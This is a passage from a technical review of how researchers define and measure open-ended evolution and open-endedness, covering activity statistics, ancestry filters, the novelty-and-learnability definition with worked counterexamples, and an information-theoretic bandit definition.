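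After his system passed the test, Channon looked for faults in the test itself. He objected that mean activity depends too heavily on a few old components. Suppose that a system always has 50 components, of which one lasts forever and 49 change at every step. The mean is then (t + 49)/50, which is about 21 after 1,000 steps and about 20,000 after a million. One permanent component is enough to make the mean grow without bound, while the median stays at 1. His more serious objection was that the shadow's population drifts under random selection until, after a few million steps, it no longer resembles the real one. It therefore can't show what would happen to the real population by chance.

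Channon therefore built a second version in which the program resets the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 steps. A component gains a point if it survives to the next record in the real run but not in the shadow, loses a point if the reverse happens, and otherwise keeps its score. A component with no effect on its carriers is equally likely to gain or lose, so its score wanders around zero. The lowest score in a run therefore indicates how far luck can carry a component in either direction. No score in any of the 20 new runs fell as low as −30, so he set the threshold for adaptive significance at 30. Geb passed again, and this time median activity also grew without an apparent limit. Three runs nearly died out and two stagnated.

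These results are good evidence that selection in Geb kept preserving new genetic rules more often than chance would, for as long as Channon ran the system. The test also seems hard to pass with an unlifelike system. Channon cites Stout and Spector, who deliberately designed such systems to try to pass it and failed.

But passing the test reveals little about what the new rules did. Channon could describe the first successful species, whose members turned in tight circles while killing and mating, and some "rebels" that learned to face them and attack. He could say only that later species resembled earlier ones but differed from them. He considers it practically impossible to understand, or even identify, new behaviours in Geb as they emerge. In later work that Packard and colleagues summarise, he found that the maximum complexity of Geb's individuals grows only logarithmically with the size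 of the world and of the networks, so each tenfold increase in both sizes adds the same amount.

Channon has since combined five methods of analysis into a longer procedure that also tracks complexity. In *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) write that the most important remaining challenge is to make complexity grow faster than this as the system gets larger. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) used genes as components and found unbounded total activity in another simulated world, but they claim only a partial pass.

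### Filtering by descendants

MODES, a set of measures that Emily Dolson and co-authors published in 2019, filters out short-lived mutants using ancestry instead of a shadow. An organism counts only if it still has living descendants a fixed number of generations later. MODES measures change, novelty, diversity and complexity among the organisms that pass this filter. It needs a complete record of which organism descended from which, which simulations can easily keep.

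Suppose the filter leaves types A and B at the first check, B and C at the second, and A and C at the third. At the second check, C counts towards both change and novelty. At the third, A counts towards change because it was missing from the second check, but not towards novelty because it was present at the first. A system that cycled through the same types forever would continue to show change, but its novelty would fall to zero.

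Lineages can pass this filter by luck. In an asexual population of 100 where every organism is equally likely to reproduce, chance alone will eventually leave one of the original 100 as the ancestor of the whole population. The filter would keep that lineage even though selection played no part in its success. Requiring descendants to last longer removes more of the short-lived mutants, but it also delays the result, because an organism can't be classified as new or old until enough generations have passed.

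### Hintze's simple system

In 2019 Arend Hintze presented the program mentioned earlier, which endlessly produces new entities that are statistically much alike. He claimed that it met all the requirements for open-ended evolution suggested in several earlier papers. Taylor (2020) describes the program in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* and disputes what Hintze concluded from it.

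Hintze's agents all start at the centre of a grid, and each follows its genome, a list of "left", "right" and "forward" instructions. Every square an agent crosses earns it points in inverse proportion to the number of agents that crossed the same square, so selection favours agents that go where few others go. If a square is worth 1 point to a lone visitor, an agent that crosses ten squares, each also crossed by three other agents, earns 10 × 1/4 = 2.5 points, while one that crosses three squares alone earns 3.

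Hintze measured a genome's complexity by its size after compression with a standard program, which grew exponentially. He measured diversity by the number of single-instruction edits needed to turn a genome from one run into a genome from another, which also grew. But he admitted that the agents' behaviour was underwhelming, since they only walked along different routes. He concluded that researchers should look for better definitions of complexity and diversity, and stop pursuing open-endedness for its own sake.

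Taylor agrees that better definitions would help, but he considers high complexity and continuing innovation to be different goals. Tierra produced complex and diverse programs early on, but then significant innovation stopped, and that failure led researchers to study open-ended evolution. He also thinks Hintze misread some of the requirements, including Taylor's own.

Taylor mainly argues that Hintze's model is limited in the kinds of novelty it can produce. He distinguishes exploratory novelty, which is more of the same kind, from expansive and transformational novelty, which open up possibilities that the system did not have before. In Hintze's program, each gene specifies one of three actions, and the world has no physics through which a combination of actions could have a different kind of effect. The agents can explore ever longer routes, but they can't discover a way to do anything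 other than walk. Other agents affect how many points a route earns, but the scoring rule, the mutation process and the translation of genes into movement are fixed. By contrast, Taylor points to simulated creatures with bodies in a physical environment, where the effect of a gene depends on how the body interacts with the world.

Hintze and Taylor largely agree about Hintze's program but disagree about what it discredits. If the program meets every published requirement, Hintze has shown that the requirements were too weak. Taylor's reply explains the program's limits by examining how it works, whereas an activity statistic measures only what lasts. A neutral shadow might not have exposed the problem, because selection in Hintze's program has a real effect and rewards unusual routes. Lehman and Stanley's robots behaved similarly when two walls were removed from their maze, driving off into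 empty space at ever different angles. In both cases, something trivial can flourish because the scoring favours it.

### Who decides what matters

Persistence measures are attractive because nobody has to say which behaviours are interesting. In Geb, interactions between agents determine which rules survive. Researchers can apply the same arithmetic to fossils and software, and the results can contradict their expectations, as Echo's poor result did.

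The main objection is that somebody still chose the components. Bedau and colleagues accept that one system could fall into different classes depending on whether one counts genes or bodily traits. They also describe what they call the emergence problem, which is that one must choose the components before counting them, so the statistics do not directly detect a kind of component nobody had thought of. Packard and colleagues raise the same problem twenty-one years later.

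Bedau and his co-authors reply that major innovations usually show up at several levels. For example, a count of cell types would rise sharply when multicellular organisms appeared, even if the person counting had never heard of organisms. This works only if the new kind of thing changes the units already being counted. A count of the letters in use would not have changed when someone invented the sonnet.

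Building the shadow also involves choices. Standish measures activity by population size rather than presence alone. He applies each round of population changes to the shadow species in random order, so that in the long run every shadow species behaves like an average one. This baseline differs from both of Channon's. Geb's classification was the same under both of Channon's shadows, which is better evidence than either test alone, but most systems have not been checked this way. Two researchers who make different choices may in principle reach different verdicts on the same run, even if both calculate correctly.

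The objection has limits, because Channon's choice of component excluded two of the three unbounded classes in advance but did not guarantee the third. Selection could have stopped favouring new rules after a million steps, and Geb would then have failed the test. The analyst chooses what kind of novelty the test can detect, but whether there is any depends on what happens in the system. Stepney and Hickinbotham, who study evolving programs that resemble chemical reactions, recommend starting with generic measures like these and then using measures designed for the particular system.

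### Persistence among written artifacts

*TerraLingua* (2026) applies a related idea to language-model agents. Twenty agents start on a 50 × 50 grid, where they need food to survive, can reproduce and die after at most 100 time steps. They can also write notes that remain after the writer dies, and other agents can read, change or destroy these notes. A separate language model, called the AI Anthropologist, analyses the records without affecting the agents. It scores each note's novelty from 0 to 5 against all earlier notes from the same run, and the researchers average five such scores. It also infers which earlier notes influenced each new one, which gives every note a line of descent. The researchers calculate complexity separately, using features such as vocabulary, sentence structure and how well the text compresses.

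They ran five simulations in each of several conditions. In the table, a note is highly novel if its average score is above 4.2. The other figures are averages for each condition.

| Condition | Highly novel notes | Longest line of descent | Complexity | Time steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 0.21% | 175 | 0.68 | 1,671 |
| plenty of food, longer memory | 1.06% | 102 | 0.63 | 419 |
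| notes that nobody can read | 0.12% | short | 0.60 | 2,251 |
| instructions to be creative | 0.19% | – | 0.73 | 108 |

The world with plenty of food did best on novelty alone. The researchers prefer the standard condition because its agents kept extending earlier notes and wrote more complex ones. They argue that novelty counts as open-ended only when it comes with persistence, deep lineages and rising complexity. They point out that random noise can also be new at every moment, but nothing builds on it.

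The populations survived for very different lengths of time, however, which weakens the comparison. A longer run gives lines of descent more time to grow. Dividing the averages gives one link about every 10 steps in the standard condition and one about every 4 steps where food was plentiful, which reverses the order of the two conditions. In a longer run, each new note also has more predecessors to differ from, which may lower its novelty score. Comparing all conditions over the same number of steps would be fairer.

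The condition with unreadable notes serves as a kind of shadow. Agents can still write, but no note can influence another agent, and lines of descent stay short. The short lines are good evidence that reading matters, but this condition removes communication, not selection. A language model may also copy a note just because the text is in its context, so a note with many descendants was not necessarily useful.

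The novelty scores also depend on the run. The note "Hello, I'm alive!", which few readers would call original, received the maximum score of 5 at step 0, when there was nothing to compare it with.

### A persistence test for goals

For an autotelic agent, the components would be its goals. A goal would gain one unit of activity for each day the agent pursued it. The shadow would be a copy of the agent that received new goals at the same times and dropped the same number, but chose at random which ones to drop. A goal would count as a lasting novelty when its activity first exceeded the level that random choice could explain. Old routines such as recharging the battery would not count as new, because their activity would have passed that level long ago.

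Suppose this threshold is eight days for the robot with the blocks. The robot spends six days trying to put the red block on the blue one and another six trying to put the blue block under the red one. Neither goal passes if they are counted as separate components, but together they pass with twelve days if they are counted as one. Channon faced the same problem with genetic rules that differed only in parts that had no effect, and he solved it by deciding which parts to ignore.

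A useful gene tends to stay in the population, but an agent may abandon a goal because it has mastered it. If the robot spends five days learning to stack three blocks and then eight days on stacks of four, the first goal fails the test even though the robot uses that skill in every later attempt. One could also count those eight days toward the first goal, for a total of thirteen, but then someone must decide which later goals use which earlier ones, as the AI Anthropologist did with notes.

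The reason a goal persists also matters. If an engineer has programmed the robot to prefer goals on which it is improving, the goals that persist reflect the engineer's rule at least as much as anything the robot worked out. Taylor distinguishes, for evolution in general, between processes implemented inside a system, which can themselves evolve, and processes imposed from outside, which cannot. A robot that could revise its own rule for dropping goals would be closer to the first case.

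The robot's last goal was to leave the blocks as another robot had left them the day before. If the component is the instruction, the robot may pursue it every day for a month, which gives it an activity of 30. If each arrangement of blocks is a separate component, and the other robot never repeats one, the month contains 30 goals that each lasted one day, and none of them passes.

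## Novelty as learnable surprise

Hintze's walkers and the robots that left the opened maze never ran out of new behaviour, but an observer would soon have had nothing left to learn from them. Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore define open-endedness by what an observer can and cannot predict. They start from Lisa Soros's remark that people who watch an open-ended system will be surprised, but "in a way that makes sense in retrospect", and turn each half into a mathematical condition.

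### The definition

A system produces artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer has a model that can predict any later artifact X_T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong this prediction is. Since artifacts may be partly random, the conditions use the expected loss E[ℓ(t, T)].

The system displays novelty if

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

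In other words, if you freeze the observer's model at any moment and pick any future artifact, a less predictable one will come later. The system is learnable if

for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A system's artifacts are learnable if an observer can predict any given artifact better from a longer history of earlier artifacts than from a shorter one. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable.

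Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student who reads another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and modern particle physics harder still. But reading the earlier papers makes the later ones easier to predict, which is partly why papers cite each other. The student can also ignore a paper's font and focus on its methods. In the definition, the loss function expresses such interests by determining which errors count. The observer must choose the loss function without knowing the system. Otherwise, the observer could discard the system's artifacts, invent better ones and credit the system with them.

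The novelty condition is easier to meet than it looks, because it requires only that a frozen model's losses have no largest value. A thousand easily predicted artifacts may come between one record loss and the next, and the records may grow by less and less, as in ½, ¾, ⅞. Learnability is much stricter, because every artifact has to improve the prediction of every later one. If the system repeats itself once and the observer learns nothing from the repeat, the learnability condition fails.

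### Two televisions

Random noise is a standard problem in curiosity research. An agent that earns a reward for every wrong prediction may end up in front of a television showing static, because it can never predict the next frame. Hughes and colleagues use two such televisions to show what their conditions exclude.

The first television shows uniform random noise. Suppose each frame is a single random number between 0 and 1, and the observer predicts the average of the frames so far. With squared error as the loss, the expected loss on a future frame after seeing t frames is (1/12)(1 + 1/t), which is 0.167 after one frame, 0.092 after ten and 0.083 in the long run. The television is learnable because each frame improves the estimate of the average. But at any given t, the expected loss is the same for all future frames, so no frame is less predictable than another and the television is not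 novel. Hughes and colleagues write that it loses its novelty once the observer's model has converged, but by their formula it was never novel.

The second television changes channel from time to time, and each new channel shows noise from an arbitrary new distribution. Hughes and colleagues say the observer may experience novelty at every change, but the system is not learnable because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

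This television stays novel in the formal sense only if its channels become more and more extreme. Suppose instead that frames vary around their channel's average with a variance of 1, and that the averages vary between channels with a variance of 4. An observer who knows these figures has an expected squared loss of about 1 for the rest of the current channel and exactly 5 for every frame of every later channel. The loss rises once and then stays at 5, so the television fails the novelty condition too.

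### Compression, tolerance and time horizons

Hughes and colleagues also give a compression-based version of the definition. The observer encodes each artifact as a string of bits, using everything it has seen so far. The system is novel if there is always a later artifact with a longer code, and learnable if a longer history shortens the code of every later artifact. They conjecture that the two versions are equivalent "under appropriate conditions".

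The compression version differs because the length of a code is a whole number of bits. Taken literally, it requires that seeing each artifact shorten the observer's code for every later one by at least one bit. The code for artifact 1,000 would have to shrink by at least 998 bits between the observer seeing the first artifact and seeing the 999th. Average code lengths could fall by fractions of a bit, but the published formulas do not use averages.

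The observer may also discard some detail, as long as the reconstructed artifact differs from the original by less than a fixed amount. Allowing more error shortens the codes, so each artifact has a code length for each level of error instead of a single one. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether a system should meet the conditions at every level of error or only on average.

They describe their learnability condition as "rather strict" and suggest a more practical one:

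P(ℓ(t′, T) ≥ ℓ(t, T)) < δ

Under this version, a longer history may fail to improve a prediction, as long as the probability of this is less than δ. This version does not specify a value for δ, or whether it should stay constant as the history grows.

No real observer can watch forever, so Hughes and colleagues introduce a time horizon τ and consider only artifacts that appear before it. A system is finitely open-ended with horizon τ if it meets both conditions up to τ, and infinitely open-ended if it meets them for every τ.

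With a finite horizon, the novelty condition read literally fails for every system, because nothing comes after the last artifact. One could exempt that artifact, but then the condition would only require it to be less predictable than all the others. A system would pass if a frozen model's losses on successive artifacts were 9, 1, 1, 1 and 10, but fail if they were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3. A researcher with a finite run could look for a rising trend instead, but would have to decide how steep it must be.

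### Counting and drifting

Two simple sequences show how the definition can fail. The calculations below apply the formulas of Hughes and colleagues directly, but the examples are not theirs.

The first sequence is 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose the observer always predicts the last number it has seen, and the loss is the squared error. After the first three numbers it predicts 3 for every later one, so its losses grow without limit (1, 4, 9 and so on) and the sequence is novel. The sequence is also learnable, because the loss for the number 10 falls from 81 after the observer has seen one number to 1 after it has seen nine. Counting is therefore open-ended for this observer. For an observer who knows the rule, every loss is zero and both conditions fail.

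The choice of loss matters as well. If the first observer scores each prediction only as right or wrong, its loss is always 1, because it is wrong about every future number however long it watches. Counting is then neither novel nor learnable.

The definition is meant to depend on the observer, so one might accept these results. But the first observer isn't learning in any ordinary sense. Its prediction of the number 10 improves only because the sequence gets closer to 10, and its prediction of the next number is still off by 1 after a million numbers. Sigaud and colleagues would call this observer naive.

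In the second sequence, each value is 0.9 times the last value plus random noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The observer knows this rule from the start. Its best prediction for h steps ahead is the current value multiplied by 0.9 h times, and the expected squared loss is the noise that accumulates on the way:

1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … + 0.81^(h−1)

The losses are 1, 1.81, 2.47 and so on, rising towards 5.26 without reaching it. The sequence is novel, because each value is harder to predict than the one before. It is also learnable, because each new observation brings the target one step closer. Yet the process is stationary, meaning its statistics never change, and the observer never learns anything new about its rule. Similarly, in a climate without seasons, Friday's weather is easier to predict on Thursday than on Monday, even for a forecaster who has nothing left to learn about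 the climate.

The table compares the expected losses for these and two other sequences. In each case, the loss depends only on how far ahead the observer has to predict.

| Sequence and observer | 1 step ahead | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| counting, predicts the last number | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | no limit |
| counting, knows the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
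| 0.9 times the last value plus noise, knows the rule | 1 | 1.81 | 2.47 | 3.00 | 3.43 | 5.26 |
| last value plus noise, knows the rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | no limit |
| noise alone, knows the rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hughes and colleagues use novelty to exclude the first television and learnability to exclude the second. In this table, however, the sequence meets both conditions simply because the distant future is harder to predict than the near future. Moving the target one step further away raises the loss, so the sequence is novel. Seeing one more value brings the target one step closer and lowers the loss again, so the sequence is also learnable. Many processes whose past gradually loses its influence will meet both conditions for the same reason.

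The version with δ gives a different result. If the noise is normally distributed, a prediction one step ahead is at least as wrong as an earlier prediction of the same value about 37% of the time. For values far in the future, this probability approaches 50% because one more observation makes so little difference. The sequence therefore fails if δ is less than 0.5, but so would many cases of real learning from noisy data. With the first television, for example, each additional frame improves the estimated average only slightly, so the new prediction of a frame is often worse than the old one.

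### Tracking a state and learning a rule

Hughes and colleagues themselves suggest one remedy, which is to subtract from the loss an estimate of the irreducible randomness that no model could predict. For the sequence with the factor 0.9, subtracting the noise of a single step leaves losses of 0, 0.81, 1.47 and so on, which still satisfy both conditions. Subtracting all the noise that will accumulate before the target arrives leaves zero everywhere, so the sequence correctly fails them. But this requires someone who already knows which part of the loss is noise. It also changes nothing for the observer who watches the counting sequence, which has no noise.

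A more general remedy is to separate tracking the current state from learning the rule. In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby study predictive information, the information a series' past contains about its future. They simulated three chains of a billion spins, each pointing up or down. In the first chain, neighbouring spins influenced each other with a fixed strength. Only the last spin was useful for predicting the next, so predictive information levelled off.

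In the second chain, the strength of the influence between neighboring spins took a new random value every 400,000 spins. An observer could estimate the current strength more accurately from a longer stretch of the chain, and predictive information grew with the logarithm of the stretch's length. The third chain also had influences between distant spins, so an observer had many strengths to learn, and predictive information grew even faster.

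The sequence with the factor 0.9 resembles the first chain. If the noise is normal and the observer knows the rule, the past contains about 1.2 bits of information about the future, all of it in the most recent value. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* likewise describes irregular processes for which the best predictions depend only on the immediate past. An observer gains only a finite amount of information about the future of such a process, however long they watch it.

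*How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data* (Morawski, Després and Rehm, 2025) uses a learning curve based on the same idea. The curve measures how much more uncertain the next value is for an observer who has seen k past values than for one who has seen the whole past. If only the last m values matter, the curve is zero once k reaches m. If the process has p unknown parameters, then for large k the curve falls as p/(2k).

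An observer who must estimate the factor 0.9 from the data has one unknown parameter. The formula gives a remaining disadvantage of about 0.05 nats after 10 values and 0.005 after 100, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. This observer is learning the rule, but learns less from each further value.

One could turn this into a practical test by running two copies of an observer, one that sees the whole history and one that sees only the most recent m artifacts, and having both predict the same later artifact. If the whole history gives no advantage, the observer is only tracking the current state. With m = 1, both the naive counting observer and the forecaster who knows the factor 0.9 fail the test.

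The tester still has to choose m. If the next artifact depends on the last ten and m is 5, the copy with the whole history will do better even if it has learned nothing about the rule. The formulas for the learning curve also assume a stationary process, but a system that keeps producing new kinds of artifact is not stationary. Bialek and colleagues show that in a stationary process, predictive information always grows more slowly than the length of the series. The average amount learned per observation therefore falls towards zero, even in their third chain.

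### Requiring a minimum gain

Another remedy would be to require every new artifact to reduce the loss by at least some fixed amount. This excludes the sequence with the factor 0.9. When the target is 21 steps away, one more observation reduces the expected loss by only 0.015, and the reduction is even smaller for more distant targets.

Other sequences still pass a minimum-gain test. If each value is the last value plus noise, each observation reduces the expected loss for every later value by exactly 1, even though an observer who knows this rule has nothing more to learn about it. The naive counting observer also gains at least 1 each time. Requiring a minimum gain therefore doesn't remove the need to separate the state from the rule.

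The rule can also exclude too much. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1 and the minimum gain is 0.01, no system can pass for more than about a hundred artifacts, because the loss cannot fall any further. The rule would also exclude an observer who keeps learning but gains less each time.

Some recent work measures the size of the gain instead of requiring a minimum. In *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026), a program called the Creator produces images and another, the Appraiser, learns from them. The Creator's reward is the Appraiser's loss before learning minus its loss afterwards. If the loss for an image falls from 8 to 3, the reward is 5. The reward is 0 for a familiar image whose loss stays at 1, and also for random noise whose loss stays at 8. The reward depends on the Appraiser and on how long it has to learn.

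*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) offers a way to describe what such a learner gains. It divides the information in data into a random part and a structured part, which it defines as what an observer with limited computing power can extract. A configuration file full of random passwords and file paths contains a lot of information but almost no structure to learn.

An observer's learning can be measured only after it happens. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) argues that a self-improving system has to predict what it will learn before spending much computing power on it. The paper concludes that the main predictor of further progress is how long progress has already been stalled. It supports the theory with experiments on three simple kinds of program.

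### Learning something useful

*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, by Yifan Zhu and Benjamin Van Roy (June 2026), raises a different objection, that novelty and learnability do not show whether an agent's capabilities are growing. An agent may keep producing new policies that an observer can learn from, yet acquire no information that helps it perform better.

Their own definition applies to bandits, which are problems where an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. The name comes from slot machines. The agent does not know some facts about its environment, written θ, and has to learn about them from the rewards. The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ that a choice of action must contain to earn ρ on average:

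B_ρ = the smallest possible I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing an action A whose expected reward is at least ρ

Here I(θ; A) is the mutual information between θ and A, which measures how closely the choice of action depends on the unknown facts. If an agent picks actions without regard to θ, the mutual information is zero.

Suppose a machine has two levers. One always gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and each is equally likely to be the one that gives the reward. An agent that chooses at random earns 0.5 on average, so a reward of 0.5 has a bit-equivalent of zero. To earn 1 every time, the agent needs to know which lever gives the reward, which is one bit of information. To average 0.75, it needs to choose the right lever three times out of four, and the bit-equivalent is 0.19 bits.

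Zhu and Van Roy take the bit-equivalent of the agent's expected reward at each step and average these values over the first T steps of a run. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to T. The agent must therefore keep reaching reward levels that require steadily more information.

No bandit with a finite number of actions can meet this standard. With 1,024 levers, ten bits are enough to identify any lever, so no reward level can have a bit-equivalent above ten bits. This limit holds even if the agent learns far more than ten bits. For example, if each lever has a fixed reward that can be any real number between 0 and 1, a single pull reveals infinitely many digits, and so an infinite amount of information, but almost none of it helps the agent choose a lever.

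Infinitely many levers are not enough either, if their payoffs are independent and follow the same distribution. After T pulls the agent has tried at most T levers, and naming the best of them takes at most log₂ T bits, which is 10 bits after 1,024 pulls and only about 20 after a million.

Zhu and Van Roy then construct an environment that does pass, which they call the insatiable linear bandit. It is like an endless row of switches. In each round the agent turns on any finite number of them, and the reward is the sum of their contributions plus noise. Each switch's contribution is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, so only about 16% of the switches are helpful. An agent that turns on switches blindly should expect a negative reward, but one that finds the helpful switches can keep them on and look for more, and its reward can grow without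 limit. Each unit of expected reward requires at least 2 nats of information, or about 2.9 bits.

Standard methods fail in this environment. An agent that never considers more than the first M switches has 2^M possible actions, which limits the bit-equivalent to M bits. An agent that considers all the switches at once also fails if it uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random guess from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if the guess were true. In any such guess, about 16% of the infinitely many untried switches look helpful, so the agent would have to turn on infinitely many switches, most of them harmful.

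The successful agent considers a limited number of switches for a while, then a larger number for longer, and so on. Zhu and Van Roy prove that its average bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time, and that no agent can do fundamentally better. They acknowledge that someone has to supply the schedule for expanding the search.

### How far the bit-equivalent depends on a viewpoint

The bit-equivalent depends on the designer's prior knowledge, even though it has no observer who watches artifacts appear. Zhu and Van Roy treat θ as a random variable that represents the designer's uncertainty before the agent starts. An engineer who had wired the two-lever machine would know which lever pays, so θ would not be uncertain and every attainable reward would have a bit-equivalent of zero. The insatiable bandit would not be open-ended for a designer who had a complete list of the contributions. The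 designer's prior has much the same role as the observer's model in the definition by Hughes and colleagues.

Growth in the bit-equivalent also doesn't guarantee much growth in performance. In a variant of the insatiable bandit, the expected reward can never exceed 1. Zhu and Van Roy prove that this environment is still open-ended, because getting closer to 1 keeps requiring more information. Their lower bound on the information required is about 11 bits for a reward of 0.99, 18 bits for 0.999 and 25 bits for 0.9999. Each step adds about 7 bits to the bound, but the second improves the reward by only a tenth as much as the first. An agent could satisfy the definition for years while its performance improved by amounts too small to notice.

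Zhu and Van Roy's objection to novelty and learnability is still sound if the aim is to build agents that become more capable. It matters less for an observer of art or evolution, who may not be interested in any particular reward. The bit-equivalent also needs one reward function for the whole run. An autotelic robot has a different test of success for each goal, so someone would first have to decide how to combine them. Zhu and Van Roy name as a main limitation that the definition so far covers only bandits, in which actions do not change the state of the world. It therefore does not cover a robot that stacks blocks, because each move changes what is on the table.

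### Applying the definition

Researchers could test the 2024 definition directly by saving a copy of the observer after each new artifact and having every copy predict all the later ones. The losses would form a triangular table, with a row for each copy and a column for each artifact. Novelty requires that no row has a largest value, and learnability requires that the losses fall from top to bottom in every column.

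Researchers often use the definition without such a table. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) restates it formally and uses it as a premise in a safety argument. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) cites it in a search for simulated worlds that keep producing new images. The search scores each image by comparing it with the most similar earlier one, using the internal representation of a model trained on images and text. According to the paper, this representation "embodies the observer". But the score involves no prediction or learning, so it is closer to novelty search than to learnable surprise.

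*TerraLingua* uses predictability as part of its complexity score, not to measure novelty. One of the score's four components is how improbable each note is under a language model. This is a kind of loss, but it doesn't show whether reading earlier notes makes later ones easier to predict.

Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) argue explicitly that their system, ROTATE, meets both conditions. ROTATE trains an agent to cooperate with partners it has never met, in a cooking game and a food-collecting game. It alternates between generating a teammate with whom the agent does badly but a suitable partner would do well, and training the agent with all the teammates generated so far.

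The teammates are the artifacts and the agent is the observer. The loss is the agent's regret, which is the teammate's score with its best partner minus its score with the agent. If these scores are 100 and 70, the regret is 30. Regret measures how badly the agent cooperates with the teammate, and the agent does not have to predict anything explicitly.

Wang and colleagues argue that novelty holds "by construction", because ROTATE trains each new teammate to maximise the agent's regret. But the novelty condition concerns a frozen copy of the agent, while ROTATE trains each teammate against the latest version. It trains teammate 20 to be difficult for the agent as it was after iteration 19, and that teammate could be easy for the agent as it was after iteration 5. Trying to maximise regret also doesn't guarantee that regret will be higher than before.

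In most of the six tasks, the highest regret in each iteration declined over time. This decline doesn't support the claim of novelty, but it doesn't refute it either, because each measurement involves a different version of the agent. In one task, the regret stayed negative after the eighth iteration, so the agent worked better with each new teammate than the partner trained specifically for that teammate did.

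Wang and colleagues also examined 30 teammates from the food-collecting game and found that two of them did nothing and scored zero with every partner tested. If the agent also scored zero with an idle teammate at every stage of its training, its regret was always zero. In that case, a longer history could not have reduced the loss, so strict learnability would fail for these two teammates.

The evidence for learnability is better. The agent's performance with a separate set of test teammates improved during training, and Wang and colleagues show that, for any given teammate, a higher normalised score is equivalent to lower regret. ROTATE also achieved higher average scores than six other methods on five of the six tasks. These results show that the agent learned to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, but the definition concerns teammates that ROTATE itself generates later, and the test teammates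 came from other sources.

The missing measurements would be fairly easy to make for a run of this size. Researchers could save the agent after each iteration and pair every saved copy with every later teammate. For 30 teammates, this would require 435 pairings, which would fill the triangular table and test both conditions directly.

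## Choosing the observer and checking the judges

Hughes and colleagues describe the observer in their definition as "a free parameter of great importance". Once someone has fixed the observer, an experiment could test whether a system is open-ended. Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers because they want systems to produce things that people value, but they allow other observers so that the definition also covers biological evolution and systems that might exceed human abilities.

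### Verdicts on existing systems

The table lists their verdicts on several systems. They reached these by argument, without recording any observer's predictions.

| System | Observer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | expert Go player | open-ended |
| AlphaZero | average Go player | novel early on, but eventually not learnable |
| AlphaZero | oracle who knows the best strategy | never novel |
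| AdA | person predicting the agent's abilities | open-ended for about a month |
| POET | person modelling the environments | open-ended until the agents can solve every terrain |
| model trained on a fixed dataset | anyone who can model that dataset | not open-ended |

AlphaGo and the later AlphaZero are programs that play the board game Go, and the artifacts here are the successive policies each program produces as it trains against itself. AlphaGo's policies are novel to experts because they include winning moves that a professional would be unlikely to make. They are also learnable, since people who study them win more often against the program. But further training produces policies that beat those people too.

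If an expert's loss is the share of games the expert loses to each new policy, it cannot exceed 100%. Novelty requires the loss to keep reaching new highs, so the increases must eventually become tiny, such as from 99% to 99.9%.

AlphaZero stops being learnable sooner for an average player, once its style becomes too unusual. The oracle predicts how well each AlphaZero policy will do against perfect play, and finds none of them novel. This result depends on what the oracle tries to predict. Knowing the best move in every position doesn't tell you which mistakes a half-trained program will make, so an oracle who had to predict AlphaZero's actual moves could often be wrong.

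AdA is an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. A person watching its progress would keep finding new abilities, which appear in an understandable order because the training method favours tasks from which the agent can learn. Novelty levels off after about a month of training, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the limited variety of tasks and the size of the agent's network. However, the time this takes depends on computing speed. On faster computers, the same run would produce exactly the same artifacts, but novelty would level off sooner.

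POET generates environments together with agents that can solve them. Its mutations make the environments both novel and learnable. They produce unexpected terrain, but each mutation is small, so an environment's features are largely predictable from its ancestors. POET will run out of novelty once its agents can solve every terrain that its encoding can represent.

Hughes and colleagues gave foundation models their least favourable verdict. They reason that if a model could learn the distribution of a fixed dataset, an observer can learn it too, and will eventually find nothing new in the model's output. People may still think the model is open-ended because their memory is limited. They compare this to someone reading Wikipedia articles in order of difficulty. The reader keeps finding surprises, and earlier articles help with later ones, until the reader starts to forget. Someone who has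 forgotten what a derivative is will find the article on the chain rule harder, so a longer reading history no longer helps.

### Fixed datasets and the agents of 2026

Hughes and colleagues qualified this conclusion in two ways. Developers periodically retrain their models on new data, including data from the models' own interactions, so the dataset is not really fixed. A model's output also depends on the text in its context. In principle, a model could use its context to keep recombining ideas, if something outside the model checked which combinations were valid.

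Mathematics offers such a check. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites this announcement as evidence of what automated research can achieve. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

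A correct proof of a previously unproved statement is new relative to the mathematical literature, so the 2024 verdict cannot mean that a model trained on existing text never produces anything new. Strictly speaking, the verdict applies only to an observer who can model the whole training dataset, which no mathematician can do. The argument for it also depends on the assumption that a system with fixed statistics must stop being novel. The earlier sequence in which each value was 0.9 times the last plus noise is a counterexample, because it has fixed statistics and meets both conditions.

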